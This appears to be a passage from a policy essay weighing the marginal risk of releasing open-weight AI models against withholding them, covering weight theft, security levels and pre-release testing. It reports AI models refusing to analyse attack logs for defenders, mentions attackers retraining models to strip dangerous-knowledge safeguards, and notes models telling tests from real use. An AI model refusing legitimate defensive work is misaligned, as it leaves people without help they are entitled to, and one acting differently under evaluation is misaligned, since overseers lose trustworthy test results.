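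Williams and colleagues raise other problems. A company can't easily measure a competitor's model or know all of its safeguards. Some risks also grow with the number of users, and two models with different strengths may be more dangerous together than either alone. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had caused more deaths.

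The choice of baseline may matter most. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers were inconsistent about whether they compared a new model with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. With the second baseline, each small increase can look acceptable while the total risk climbs. If each release raises the risk by 5 percent over the previous level, 12 releases raise it by about 80 percent.

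The blog post *Marginal risk is BS* adds the moral objection that a laboratory isn't excused for risking a pandemic just because another laboratory is equally careless. This is a fair criticism of a developer that uses other people's recklessness to justify its own. It is less persuasive against calculating marginal risk, because a developer still needs to know whether withholding a model would prevent any harm. But the impossibility argument conveniently assumes that the thief already has the model, when the developer's own security helps determine how likely that is.

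### When each argument succeeds

The impossibility argument is right, or nearly right, if a rival state is the only recipient that matters and would certainly steal the model soon. This could be true of a model whose dangerous uses require an army or a huge stock of chips, but probably not of one that can hack into hospital networks, because a gang could use that ability too.

The argument also works if security is so weak that nearly everyone could steal the model. If all 223 groups had a 95 percent chance of stealing it, about 212 would succeed, and release would add only about 11 more holders. But security that poor is usually cheap to improve. Even the weak security in the example kept out 95 percent of the criminal groups.

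Release also adds little if an equally capable open model already exists. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published in August 2025. On a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Leading open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed about as well, which suggests that releasing gpt-oss-120b added little. However, the best models on the test scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate of human expert performance, so a release can add little risk even when the model's abilities are worrying.

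Finally, release is justified if its benefits exceed the harm it adds. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma note in *Open-Access AI* (Lawfare, 2024) that Zuckerberg could have defended Llama this way, instead of claiming that open models are safer than closed ones.

Whether publishing a model is better than keeping it closed also depends on how well the closed model would be secured. Suppose publishing brings benefits worth 280 and causes harms of 520, as in the third row of the table. The net harm is then 240, which is less than the 290 expected from a closed model with weak security but more than the 210.4 expected with strong security. Publishing would be better than strong security only if the extra protection cost more than about 30.

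The cost-raising argument holds when many actors could do serious harm with the model, few of them could steal it, and no open model is as good. It also holds against a top-tier state if security delays the theft long enough to matter. If a frontier model has strong hacking or biological capabilities, many actors could probably do serious harm with it, and there is probably no open model as good. How many of them could steal it depends on the developer. SL3 security should keep out criminals, but many states could probably still steal the model.

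The four steps of the impossibility argument therefore fare differently.

| Step | Assessment |
|---|---|
| No achievable security will stop a determined top-tier state | True of today's companies; unproven as a permanent limit |
| That state will obtain the weights | Depends on whether it makes the model a priority, and on how long the theft takes |
| That state is the recipient to worry about | Often true if it means the most dangerous recipient; false if it means the only one, for any model that smaller groups can use to do serious harm |
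| Withholding the weights buys no safety | False for most frontier models; nearly true if an equally capable open model exists or almost everyone could steal the model |

### Certain costs and speculative harms

The best reply from supporters of open release is that withholding a model definitely deprives allies, startups and researchers of something useful, while the harm it prevents is a forecast. Each pᵢ and hᵢ in the formula is a guess, and a policy based on guesses can do real damage.

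Some of that damage has already happened. In July 2026, attackers broke into Hugging Face, which hosts many open models. OpenAI's closed models were reportedly behind the break-in. James (2026) reports in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus refused to analyse the logs of the attack. Hugging Face used the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 for the investigation instead.

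The case shows that restrictions can fail defenders when they urgently need help, but not that Anthropic should have published Fable 5. Anthropic could have given trusted investigators a less restricted version. GLM-5.2 was also good enough for the job, although it was months behind the frontier.

The benefits of release, like the harms, should be measured against what people could do without it. If the weights stay closed, a startup that can pay for access to the model, or use a slightly older open one, loses only the difference between that option and having the weights. Suppose 1,000 research groups would each gain one unit of benefit from having the weights, but 900 of them could get 80 percent of that gain through paid access. Release then adds 100 + 900 × 0.2, or 280 units, instead of 1,000. The loss is greater for people who need to examine the weights or can't send confidential data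 to another company. Nobel and colleagues add that weights alone let people adapt a model but not rebuild it, because they still lack the training data.

The harms are speculative too, but to different degrees. Criminals already use open models for hacking, whereas nobody has shown that an open model enabled a biological attack. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns against treating the lack of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety. That record is some evidence about the models people already have, but much weaker evidence about more capable ones.

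Astral Codex Ten uses this uncertainty to argue for patience. According to the essay, open models will probably cause some costly hacks or a few deaths before they cause a catastrophe, and governments would then quickly ban them. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the median death toll in recorded attacks is zero. The essay concedes that AI might advance so fast that no small attack comes before a large one. A ban also couldn't recall models that had already been released, so the warning would come too late if one of them was already capable enough for a large attack.

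Testing a model before release can replace some of the guesses with evidence. In its July 2026 response to the industry letter, Anthropic called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome, but its proposal would apply to its own models too.

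Tests of an open model have to cover what other people could modify it to do. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers try to remove the safeguards and retrain the model for misuse, because attackers will. They report that attackers have defeated some methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model by retraining it on as few as ten unrelated examples. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data is more durable and also limits what a thief can do. But models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use, so a reassuring result may still understate the danger.
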